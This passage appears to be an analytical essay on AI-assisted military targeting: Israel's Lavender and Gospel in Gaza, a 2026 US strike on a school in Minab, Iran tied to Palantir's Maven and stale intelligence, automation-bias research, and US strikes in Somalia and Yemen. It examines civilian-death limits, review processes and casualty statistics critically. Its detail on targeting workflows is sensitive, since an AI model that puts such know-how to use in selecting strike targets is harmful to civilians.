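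Accuracy still matters because an attack on a man who is not a militant offers no military advantage, so nothing can justify the deaths of his family. Up to 1,500 of the 15,000 permitted deaths are of this kind. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, which does not bind Israel as a treaty, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt the person's status. An army that accepts a 10% error rate in advance and checks only the target's sex has made the errors part of its policy. One source told +972 Magazine that the army treated mistakes "statistically".

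A fixed limit does not by itself break the rule of proportionality, because an army could set a maximum of 15 and still require an officer to weigh each strike below it. The military says its officers did this, but the officers who spoke to +972 said the number worked as blanket permission for strikes on junior targets. Other forces have set very different limits. Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against the Islamic State group, said in 2021 that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. He needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike he expected to kill 15 civilians.

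The ceiling also depends on the forecast of civilian deaths, which had serious technical faults. According to Kingsley, the army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left each one. Officers typically assumed that the same share had left each building in the sector. The method failed when the phone network was down or when displaced relatives crowded into one house. On 16 November 2023, a strike that the military said was aimed at a tunnel hit the home of the Malaka family in a largely empty neighbourhood. Two surviving brothers counted 52 people inside, of whom at least 42 died. The formula would have produced an estimate of only a few people. With a correct count, a limit of 20 might have stopped the strike, so better software could have saved lives here even under a permissive rule.

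### How faster target production changes a campaign

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its targeting centre, with the help of AI, had produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. Taken at face value, the second rate is 730 times the first, but as Great Reporter points out, these are rates of producing targets, not numbers of strikes. The comparison is also between a slow period and the peak of a war.

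The numbers of targets struck rose less steeply. +972 Magazine collected the figures below; the daily averages follow from them.

| Campaign in Gaza | Length | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 days | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 days | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 days | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 days | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 days | 15,000 | 429 |

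Intelligence sources who had served in the earlier campaigns said that the air force ran out of targets of military value after about three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. A shortage of targets limits a campaign even if nobody intends it to, because commanders must then find new targets, attack less important ones or stop. In 2023 the attacks continued at about three times the daily rate of 2021.

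The software cannot explain all of the increase. Producing 100 targets a day for 35 days gives 3,500, less than a quarter of the number struck. The army also had a bank of vetted targets from before the war, although Kingsley reports that the air force used up much of it within days. The AI-assisted centre was already working in 2021, but by these accounts the army still ran out of targets that year. An important difference in 2023 was that the definition of a target now included every junior fighter, and therefore tens of thousands of homes.

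Raising the civilian-death limit also released targets that the army already had on file. According to +972 Magazine's sources, each file on a private home states how many civilians an attack is likely to kill. An order called "Collateral Damage 5" authorises strikes on every home with a figure of five or less. If commanders raise the limit to 20, homes with figures from six to 20 immediately become available as targets too. A higher limit therefore raises both the number of strikes and the permitted deaths per strike in the identity for civilian deaths.

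Speed also increased the risk to civilians. Eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between the assessment of that risk and the strike. In November 2023, a strike aimed at a money changer with links to Islamic Jihad killed two women. Officers had last checked on him seven hours earlier, and he had since left.

### Whether the software was only a tool

A defender of the software can argue that commanders decided whom to attack and how many civilians to risk, and that the programs only helped carry out these decisions. The order that allowed 20 civilian deaths per strike supports this, because it dates from the first day of the war, about two weeks before the army approved the wide use of Lavender. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rise blocks and public buildings, and Lavender does not select buildings. Israel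 had also bombed family homes in 2014, killing 606 people, and a 2015 UN report described those strikes as a new pattern and a potential war crime.

The demand for more targets came partly from Israel's leadership. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* relays a +972 report that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, when told that the air force had hit 1,500 targets in 48 hours, asked why it had not hit 5,000. TRT is Turkey's state broadcaster and openly hostile to Israel, so this second-hand account of a closed meeting deserves caution.

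It is uncertain how long the army relied on Lavender for junior targets. One officer told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, and ended mainly because the army wanted to save bombs. Another said that the list did not include everyone Lavender had marked until a few weeks into the war. If the first officer is right, most of these strikes on junior militants came before the army approved Lavender's lists for automatic use.

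Yet the army could hardly have carried out the order against junior fighters by the old method. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked these men before the war, so it had no list of them. If an analyst needed one working day to build a proper case against one man, 300 analysts would need about four months to cover 37,000 men. At 20 seconds per man, a single analyst could get through the whole list in 206 hours. The one-day figure is an assumption, but any realistic figure would have left most of the permission to attack junior fighters unused in the first weeks. Commanders gave that permission, and the software and very short checks made it possible to use it on a large scale.

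Proposing fewer targets might not have reduced deaths. Without lists of names, the army might have bombed whole districts or relied more on artillery. B. defended the software, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

The software also influenced choices that the objection attributes to commanders. Officers said the army attacked men at home partly because the surveillance systems could easily link almost any man to a family house. Fixed limits on civilian deaths saved time when the target lists were long. One officer said he added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Such a decision would once have taken many people months of work, and in retrospect he thought it was a serious one for someone of his rank to make.

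No public evidence shows how many people died in strikes that Lavender or the Gospel proposed. To find out, investigators would need a record of each strike showing which tool proposed the target, the score and threshold, how long an analyst spent on the target, and the forecast and actual numbers of civilian deaths. The army may not have all of this. Eleven officers told Kingsley that the army rarely tried to count the civilians killed, even when it reviewed strikes afterward.

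## The Minab school strike: outdated records in a fast targeting process

In Gaza, by the officers' account, commanders expected strikes on family homes to kill civilians and set limits on how many could be killed. At Minab, a town in southern Iran, American forces destroyed a school that their records listed as a military facility. US officials have called the strike a mistake that began with outdated intelligence. The outdated record passed through a fast, software-supported targeting process, and nobody corrected it.

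The strike took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds, according to officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation.

Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg News gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. In early April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, and it is close to Bloomberg's. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), a Reuters report,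 cites Iranian officials who spoke of more than 175 dead. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives 168 as the total for adults and children together, so some outlets may have mistaken a total for a count of children. The Associated Press (2026) still had no complete list of the dead when it reconstructed the strike in July.

### The unreleased investigation

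The Pentagon has not published its findings. The fullest account comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026, which ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The reporters spoke to officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry and to more than two dozen other people, none of whom agreed to be named. The officials said they could share only part of what they knew. CNN has also published accounts from unnamed sources, who may include some of the same people.

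The evidence that the missiles were American is stronger, because much of it can be inspected. The New York Times (2026) assembled satellite images and verified videos indicating that a precision strike damaged the school at about the same time as the attacks on the naval base next door. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that only a few American allies own Tomahawks and that neither Iran nor Israel has any. President Donald Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he said that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but suggested without evidence that images of missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

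CNN's sources said the first two stages of the military's battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit, pointed to American responsibility within a week. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the Pentagon had still not ordered the third and most thorough stage by early July. A US official told him that a separate inquiry under a general had replaced that stage, but another source said both could have gone ahead together.

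The general came from outside US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, and submitted findings to Centcom in April. More than two dozen senators then asked for the complete investigation and a public version by 20 July, in a letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published. The report was still unreleased in mid-October. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, cited unnamed sources who said that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff they planned to hold it until after the elections of 3 November. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. A draft law in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon maintains that the work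 is unfinished.

### How the school kept its military classification

In 2013, satellite images showed the school building and an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that two watchtowers less than 50 metres from the school disappeared in 2016, and that the courtyard had a marked football pitch by August 2017. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and play markings. The school also had a public website.

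The main American intelligence database still classified the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official explained how this can happen. Specialists designate a building as a possible target years in advance, under several layers of oversight. The entry may then go unexamined until commanders consider a strike.

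Officials told Bloomberg that an analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the database used for targeting. The government therefore had the correct information, just as the Vincennes's computers had the correct altitude. But the officers on the Vincennes could have read the altitude on a console in front of them, while the Minab planners would have had to search a separate system for a note they had no reason to expect.

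It is unclear which images the planners used. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the New York Times reported that they relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. Such images would date from about 2019, when the pitch and the painted walls were already there, so either they were older than reported or they showed a school and nobody recognised it. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old, which would explain the mistake more easily.

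CNN's sources also said that two of the databases, the older MIDB and its AI-supported successor MARS, marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. Senior commanders approved some strikes based on these records anyway, and two sources said they did so for "expediency". *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated mobile and high-threat sites first and left many fixed sites unverified. This order has some logic, since a missile launcher can move in an hour and a building can't. But the people who use a building can change while its coordinates remain correct, so a strike that hits the intended building can still kill the wrong people.

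Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. The images of the fence and the separate entrance suggest that the school was separate from the base, but they don't contradict his claim that the base was active. The base was a lawful target, and Human Rights Watch counted at least seven other impact sites in the compound. But the school does not seem to have been hit by a missile that missed the base. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, the initial investigations show that the school itself was the target of a precision strike.

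### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared the targets beforehand, so this pace doesn't measure how long they had to check them, which is less certain. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* cites reports that the military added hundreds of locations to its lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war. According to The New Indian Express, the collapse of negotiations with Iran then left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets.

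Much of the preparation went through Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. It combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff plan and coordinate operations, including choosing targets. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each served the aims of the operation. People involved in the Pentagon's review said Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes.

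Checking whether a building is still what the record says is a separate task, and it did not necessarily become faster. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to re-verify one fixed site by getting a recent image and searching other databases. Forty analysts working ten hours a day have 1,200 hours over three days, enough to check 300 sites. If the list has 1,000 sites, the other 700 go forward on their old records. Software that produces the list in minutes reduces that number only if planners use the time saved for checking. If they add targets instead, the unchecked share grows.

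According to the officials, planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, and spreading the attack over weeks would have given up that advantage. This is a stronger reason to strike missile launchers and command posts quickly than to strike every building on the list on the first day. A shorter list might still have included the school, because the building was on file as part of the Guard's navy, a high priority for Centcom. An extra week would have helped only if somebody had used it to look at the site.

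### Reviews that relied on the same record

The site entered Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and came out among those recommended for the first day. Further reviews followed. Under US doctrine, participants in this process include intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and the commanders who approve the strike. According to the New Indian Express's summary of the Bloomberg report, confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Nobody from Centcom's civilian-harm team, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one, examined the site.

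Several reviews give much less protection when they all depend on one record. Suppose each of three reviewers fails to notice a wrong classification one time in five. If they work from separate evidence and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or eight in 1,000. If all three rely on the same database entry and look at nothing else, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the chance stays close to 200 in 1,000. Real reviews fall somewhere between the two. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to a Revolutionary Guard naval unit will correctly advise that it is a lawful target, but that advice does not test whether the entry is true.

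In these accounts, people made the decision, and nothing in them suggests that software ordered the strike or acted outside its operators' control. Cooper has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack. It is harder to establish how much the AI contributed. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from a human error common in war. The senators' letter cites a mistaken US bombing of a shelter in Iraq that killed more than 400 civilians in 1991, long before Maven. In September, however, the officials involved in the inquiry named over-reliance on AI as one of the causes.

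The two accounts are partly compatible. People misclassified the building, or failed to reclassify it, years before Maven became central to American targeting. Reliance on the software may still help explain why nobody found the error in February 2026. According to the New York Times, Maven also worked with Claude, Anthropic's language model, which helped intelligence officers identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Amnesty International USA complained in June that the public still had no further information about any use of AI in the decision to strike the school. The September accounts added the officials' claims about Maven, but no document or log from the software that outsiders could check.

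### What Centcom staff expected Maven to do

The officials said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale information and inconsistencies in the intelligence behind each target. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract.

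Palantir may therefore be right about what it agreed to supply, and the officials may be right about what the staff believed. If so, the software contributed to the harm without malfunctioning, because the staff's mistaken belief removed a safeguard. An analyst who thinks Maven checks the age of a record may move on to the next target without checking it themselves.

Palantir employs several former senior US military officials. Some have security clearances and work at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running. They were well placed to learn what users expected. No published evidence shows that they knew of the misunderstanding or that anyone at Centcom asked them about it.

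CNN's report of ignored warnings complicates this explanation. If commanders saw that the school's record was out of date and approved the strike anyway, the misunderstanding about Maven matters less, because they might have ignored another alert too. If the warnings stayed in the databases and never reached the people working in Maven, the connection between the systems was at fault. So many Iranian records may also have carried the same warning that it gave no particular reason to doubt this one. The published accounts do not show which of these happened, or whether the school's record was among those marked.

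### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias can lead a person to follow bad advice from a machine or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. The officials' account of Centcom describes the second kind of error. Staff reportedly took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, although Maven was not required to warn them.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment on how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They could then receive a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and change their answer. The researchers compared how readily participants switched and related this to their knowledge of AI.

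People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and the description of the AI system also affected the results.

If the same pattern holds in a military headquarters, staff who have just learned to use a system may be at greater risk of automation bias than complete beginners or experts. This could matter for Maven, which the Pentagon made central to its operations within about a year. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Trained targeting staff may be more careful, or they may become less careful after using a system many times without incident. The experiment tested how people respond to advice they can see, rather than to a missing warning.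 The results make the officials' explanation plausible, but they cannot show that automation bias caused the strike on the school.

### Whether Maven was technically safe

On the available evidence, Maven was technically safe in the narrow sense. Nobody has reported that it crashed, corrupted the record, let in an intruder or escaped its operators' control. Its data labelled the building as a naval facility, and Maven processed it as one. The contract is not public, so the claim that it did not require Maven to detect bad intelligence relies on the word of Palantir and two unnamed people. If they are right, testing Maven against its requirements would have found no fault.

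Maven's requirements had left out a useful check on targets. After the strike, Palantir added a function that reviews the underlying intelligence again, looks for reasons to disqualify a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a person familiar with the matter. The same person said it had already caught some anomalies. This fits Leveson's observation that accidents involving software usually originate in its requirements.

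Palantir had the function working within about seven months of the strike, but that does not prove that the company could have supplied it in the same form before the war. Comparing a record's date with that of the latest image is simple, however, and if CNN's sources are right, the Pentagon's databases were already marking old records.

A function of this kind could do a lot of good even if it made many mistakes. Suppose ten of 1,000 listed sites have become civilian, and the software flags nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Examining those 59 sites at four hours each would take 236 hours, less than one day's work for the forty analysts in the earlier example. They would find nine of the ten civilian sites without re-verifying the whole list. These numbers are invented, and Palantir has published no real ones for missed sites or false alarms.

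More accurate software would not change a limit of 15 or 20 expected civilian deaths, as in Gaza. At Minab, however, American planners had no reason to want to hit a school, so software that identified it could have led them to remove it from the target list. The software would have needed a recent image or access to the 2019 note, and staff would have had to read the alert. The commander would then have had to take the time to act on it, which CNN's account of the ignored warnings gives some reason to doubt.

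Palantir's defence has some force. Data software companies do not normally guarantee their customers' data, and Palantir cannot send staff to find out what a building in Iran is used for. A promise to detect bad intelligence might also make analysts rely on the software more. The new function has the same weakness, because analysts who see it catch a few outdated records may assume that it catches all of them. The Pentagon, which knew how old its records were, was in the best position to demand an automatic or human check. Palantir could at least have made sure users knew that Maven did not check the age of the intelligence, but whether it did so is not publicly known.

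The targeting process as a whole was unsafe, in the broad sense of the word. It allowed a school visible in commercial images to remain a target, and each group could assume that another had checked the record.

### The duty to verify the target

The main legal question is whether American forces obeyed the rule of precautions. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) pointed to the rule's requirement to do everything feasible to verify a target.

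In September 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covered the school strike and another in Lamerd the same day, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area and killed 22 people.

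The mission's report does not bind any state or court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The words about negligence matter because carelessness alone is generally not enough to make an unlawful attack a war crime. A prosecutor would have to show what particular people knew or intended.

The Department of Defense declined to comment on the UN report. Asked about the strike, a senior administration official told Bloomberg, "The United States does not target civilians." That reply addresses an accusation of deliberate killing, but not the mission's conclusion that American forces failed to make the checks needed to verify the target. A force can break the duty to verify even if it sincerely believes that everyone in a building is a combatant.

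The better defence is that commanders made a reasonable mistake. Under the law, they are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and their main database listed the building as military. They were also preparing a large attack in a hurry, and what was feasible in law depends partly on such circumstances. Iran also has duties. Amnesty International has called on the Iranian authorities to move civilians away from military sites where feasible, and this school shared a block with a naval base.

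Several points weaken this defence. The building had looked like a school for more than eight years, and anyone could have bought an image that showed it. The United States also chose the date and size of the attack, and so created much of the hurry itself. Iran's failure to move the school would not release the attacker from the duty to check. The defence is weaker still if CNN's sources are correct, because commanders who set aside a warning that a record needs review know they are acting on doubtful information. Their case would be much stronger if no such warning reached them.

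Proportionality does not justify the strike. The rule allows some incidental civilian deaths in an attack on a military objective, but the Asser Institute argues that the school cannot count as incidental damage, because it was itself the target and nothing suggests that any part of it had a military use. A limit on expected civilian deaths would not have protected the school either, since planners who mistook it for a naval facility had no reason to include schoolchildren in their forecast.

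## US strikes in Somalia and Yemen: whether AI has lowered civilian deaths

The check that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike might have kept the school off the target list. Supporters of military AI expect such gains to be common, because attackers often mistake civilians for fighters or do not know they are there. Better identification and collateral damage estimates should prevent some of the resulting deaths. The public record of US strikes in Somalia and Yemen does not show that AI has either lowered or raised the number of civilian deaths.

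### The case that AI can spare civilians

In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a report for the American research organisation CNA, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) examine how armed forces could use AI to protect civilians. They write that the debate about AI in war has mostly been about how to keep it from being indiscriminate. They start from risk factors seen in real operations and look for existing techniques that could reduce them (summarised in CNA, 2022).

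Lewis and Ilachinski discuss harm to civilians whom nobody has noticed in the area of fire. In one of their examples, a tactic meant to prevent friendly fire made this problem worse because its designers had not considered civilians. Software might help, because a drone crew concentrates on the target, while a program can monitor the whole picture and warn the crew when someone walks into the blast area. A program can also compare the image used for a collateral damage estimate with a newer image, which might have corrected the Israeli army's estimate for the Malaka family's home in Gaza.

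CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents over 20 years, each of which involved at least one of 12 "pathways to harm". In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, Marguiles (2025) notes that the US Air Force's inspector general named a lack of high-resolution video as one factor in the mistaken drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. He also cites a legal argument that the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians, part of the rule of precautions, includes efforts to use new technology such as AI. On that view, an army could be at fault if it had a tool proven to save civilians and did not use it.

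In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to protect civilians, says that AI could help militaries improve their record on civilian casualties, provided that humans remain accountable.

The argument is sound, but only as a claim about what AI could do. The 2,000 incidents are evidence of how civilians came to harm, but nobody can tell from them how many would have lived if the attackers had had better software. The benefit also depends on the civilian-death limit, because a commander with a high limit may go ahead despite a warning. An army can also cancel out the benefit by attacking more often.

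### Somalia before and after Maven

The United States has attacked al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, in Somalia since at least 2007. *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that in December 2017 the US military brought Maven's software to Baledogle, an air base there that housed American special forces. The software used computer vision to detect people and vehicles in drone video. Google was the Pentagon's first technology partner on the project, and Palantir stepped in after Google withdrew in 2018.

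*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars' records to compare the two years before that date with the two years after it. Airwars published the analysis jointly with The Intercept, an American news site. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary based on the full article, not on Airwars' underlying records. The deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from these counts.

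| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

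Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the figures support that conclusion. They do not show that Maven caused the rise in civilian deaths, and Shabibi does not claim that it did. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, he calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, gets the order of events right, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the rise.

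Other changes could explain the rise. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed an Obama-era rule that required near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* says that US forces could previously target suspected members of al-Shabaab only if they posed a threat to the United States. Under the new directive, US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American operations there, could kill anyone it judged to be a member. Shabibi also mentions that lower-ranking officers gained the power to approve strikes and that the military made more use of private contractors.

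These changes would tend to raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. They began about nine months before Maven arrived, so the period before Maven includes both strict and loose rules. Amnesty International's figures, reported by the Mail & Guardian, are 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. The number more than doubled in 2017, when Maven was in Somalia for only the last month.

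The same changes could also hide a benefit from Maven. The actual toll was 0.52 civilians per strike. If the looser rules alone would have raised it to 0.7, Maven would have saved lives. If they would have raised it only to 0.45, Maven may have caused more deaths. Airwars' data fit both possibilities equally well.

Chance could also explain part of the difference. The shares in the table correspond to about nine of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones. A gap at least this large would appear more than a quarter of the time if the true risk had stayed the same, according to a standard test that treats the strikes as independent. Deaths per strike are even less stable, because one strike can kill many people.

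### How reliable the Somalia counts are

Airwars combines local news, social media, military statements and earlier research. It finds deaths that the military misses, but it also includes strikes that may not have been American. *Appendix A* (2023), a compilation of Airwars' data on strikes against al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda, lists 329 likely US strikes. AFRICOM had claimed 245 of them, so about a quarter had no official confirmation. In an analysis that Hiiraan Online republished, the think tank New America warned that relying on Airwars' criteria without careful caveats can lead to mistaken conclusions about whether the US campaign is growing.

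The minimum figures in Shabibi's comparison add up to 104 civilian deaths in four years, more than Airwars' lower estimate for the whole campaign since 2007. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, estimates 91 to 167 deaths, counting only incidents that Airwars rated as fairly reported or that US forces had confirmed. Shabibi probably included weaker allegations, or Airwars has since revised its assessments. Neither would undermine his comparison if he treated both periods alike, but his figures can't reliably be compared with Airwars' older ones.

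It is also unclear how well Maven worked in Somalia. According to Manson, the first models detected objects with an accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Models that inaccurate could hardly have protected anyone, but the figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

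Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somalia data cannot be used to test this claim about today's product, because they concern early models from 2017 to 2019.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was travelling home with two friends after a day at an olive press. Helicopters attacked their vehicle, killing both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

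Shabibi's account of Maven's part in the attack comes from Manson's book, and the rest comes from Barakat's interviews with the US public radio network NPR. Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. Shabibi presents this vehicle as Barakat's. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

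If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not show whether the people inside were fighters. On a village road where nine out of ten vehicles belong to residents, even a perfect vehicle detector will mostly find civilian vehicles. The commander needed other evidence about the occupants, such as their behaviour or earlier intelligence, and had little time to get it with a raid under way nearby. A vehicle that appears near soldiers during a raid may reasonably look like a threat even if it is carrying three men home from work.

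At Barisha, Maven reportedly detected a vehicle that soldiers had overlooked, and the soldiers attacked the people in it. Nobody would have fired at the vehicle if it had stayed unnoticed. Lewis and Ilachinski want software to detect overlooked people so that soldiers can avoid them. The same detector can lead soldiers to avoid people or to attack them, depending on what the commander assumes about an unexpected vehicle.

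### Two campaigns in Yemen

The Houthis, an armed group that controls the Yemeni capital, Sanaa, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. The United States responded with two bombing campaigns. Operation Poseidon Archer, with Britain as the main partner, ran from 12 January 2024 to 19 January 2025 under President Biden. Operation Rough Rider ran from 15 March to 6 May 2025 under President Trump. The Yemen Data Project, which records air attacks in the country, counts 21 civilian deaths in Poseidon Archer and at least 238 in Rough Rider.

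Sources disagree about the number of strikes in the first campaign. The Houthi leader, Abdul-Malik al-Houthi, put it at 931 in a speech, according to Yemen Monitor's *Houthi Leader Claims 106 Killed, 314 Injured in US Airstrikes in 2024*. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites 930, from a 2026 study by the Yemeni human rights group Mwatana and the Costs of War research project. The Yemen Data Project, however, writes that the 339 American strikes of the second campaign surpassed the total for the first, which would put that total below 339 and contradict the other figures unless the sources count different things.

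| Campaign and source | Strikes | Deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25, Yemen Data Project | fewer than 339 | 21 civilians | more than 0.06 |
| 2024, Houthi leader | 931 | 106 people | 0.11 |
| 2024–25, his strikes with the Yemen Data Project's deaths | 931 | 21 civilians | 0.02 |
| 2025, Yemen Data Project | 339 | at least 238 civilians | at least 0.70 |
| 2025, Airwars, as reported by The Guardian | 33 | 224 civilians | 6.8 |

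The second campaign was at most about 11 times as deadly per strike as the first, based on the Yemen Data Project's figures for both. A higher estimate of about 31 times relies on dividing 21 deaths by 931 strikes, which combines two incompatible sources.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "strike". In the Yemen Data Project's records of the earlier Saudi-led campaign, a single air raid could include anything from a couple of air strikes to several dozen. Airwars' 33 strikes appear to be only those in which it recorded harm to civilians, which would explain why its rate of civilian deaths per strike is almost ten times the Yemen Data Project's for the same campaign. The death counts are closer to each other. Common Dreams reports that Mwatana estimates 208 civilian deaths in the 2025 campaign and that the Pentagon has acknowledged 153. Even the Pentagon's lower figure, divided by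 339 strikes, gives 0.45 deaths per strike. That is well above the rate that the Yemen Data Project's figures imply for 2024, unless the first campaign had fewer than about 50 strikes.

According to UCDP's *United Kingdom, United States of America*, an entry in Uppsala University's database of armed conflicts, the first campaign aimed to reduce the missile and drone threat to ships and concentrated on the coastal province of Hudaydah, while the second aimed to eliminate the Houthis' leadership and organisation. Leaders tend to be in cities, and ACLED (2025), another conflict monitor, linked the higher death toll at the start of the second campaign to strikes on urban areas such as al-Jiraf, north of Sanaa. One attack, on the fuel port of Ras Isa, killed 84 civilians, more than a third of the campaign's total. Without it, the rate would fall from 0.70 to 0.46.

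No public record shows which strikes in either campaign used AI, so comparing the campaigns cannot measure its effect. But less than eight weeks separated them, and American targeting software is unlikely to have become much worse in that time. If the technology stayed roughly the same, the choice of targets and the rules for attacking them probably explain most of the difference. A change in those choices can therefore outweigh even a large improvement in software. Software that halved the deaths per strike in 2025 would still have left the rate above 0.3.

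An investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism supports the same conclusion. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that the researchers reviewed 884 air operations between 2007 and May 2025 and linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept. The researchers used Airwars' data, so their findings have the same limits as those records.

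### Records that would settle the question

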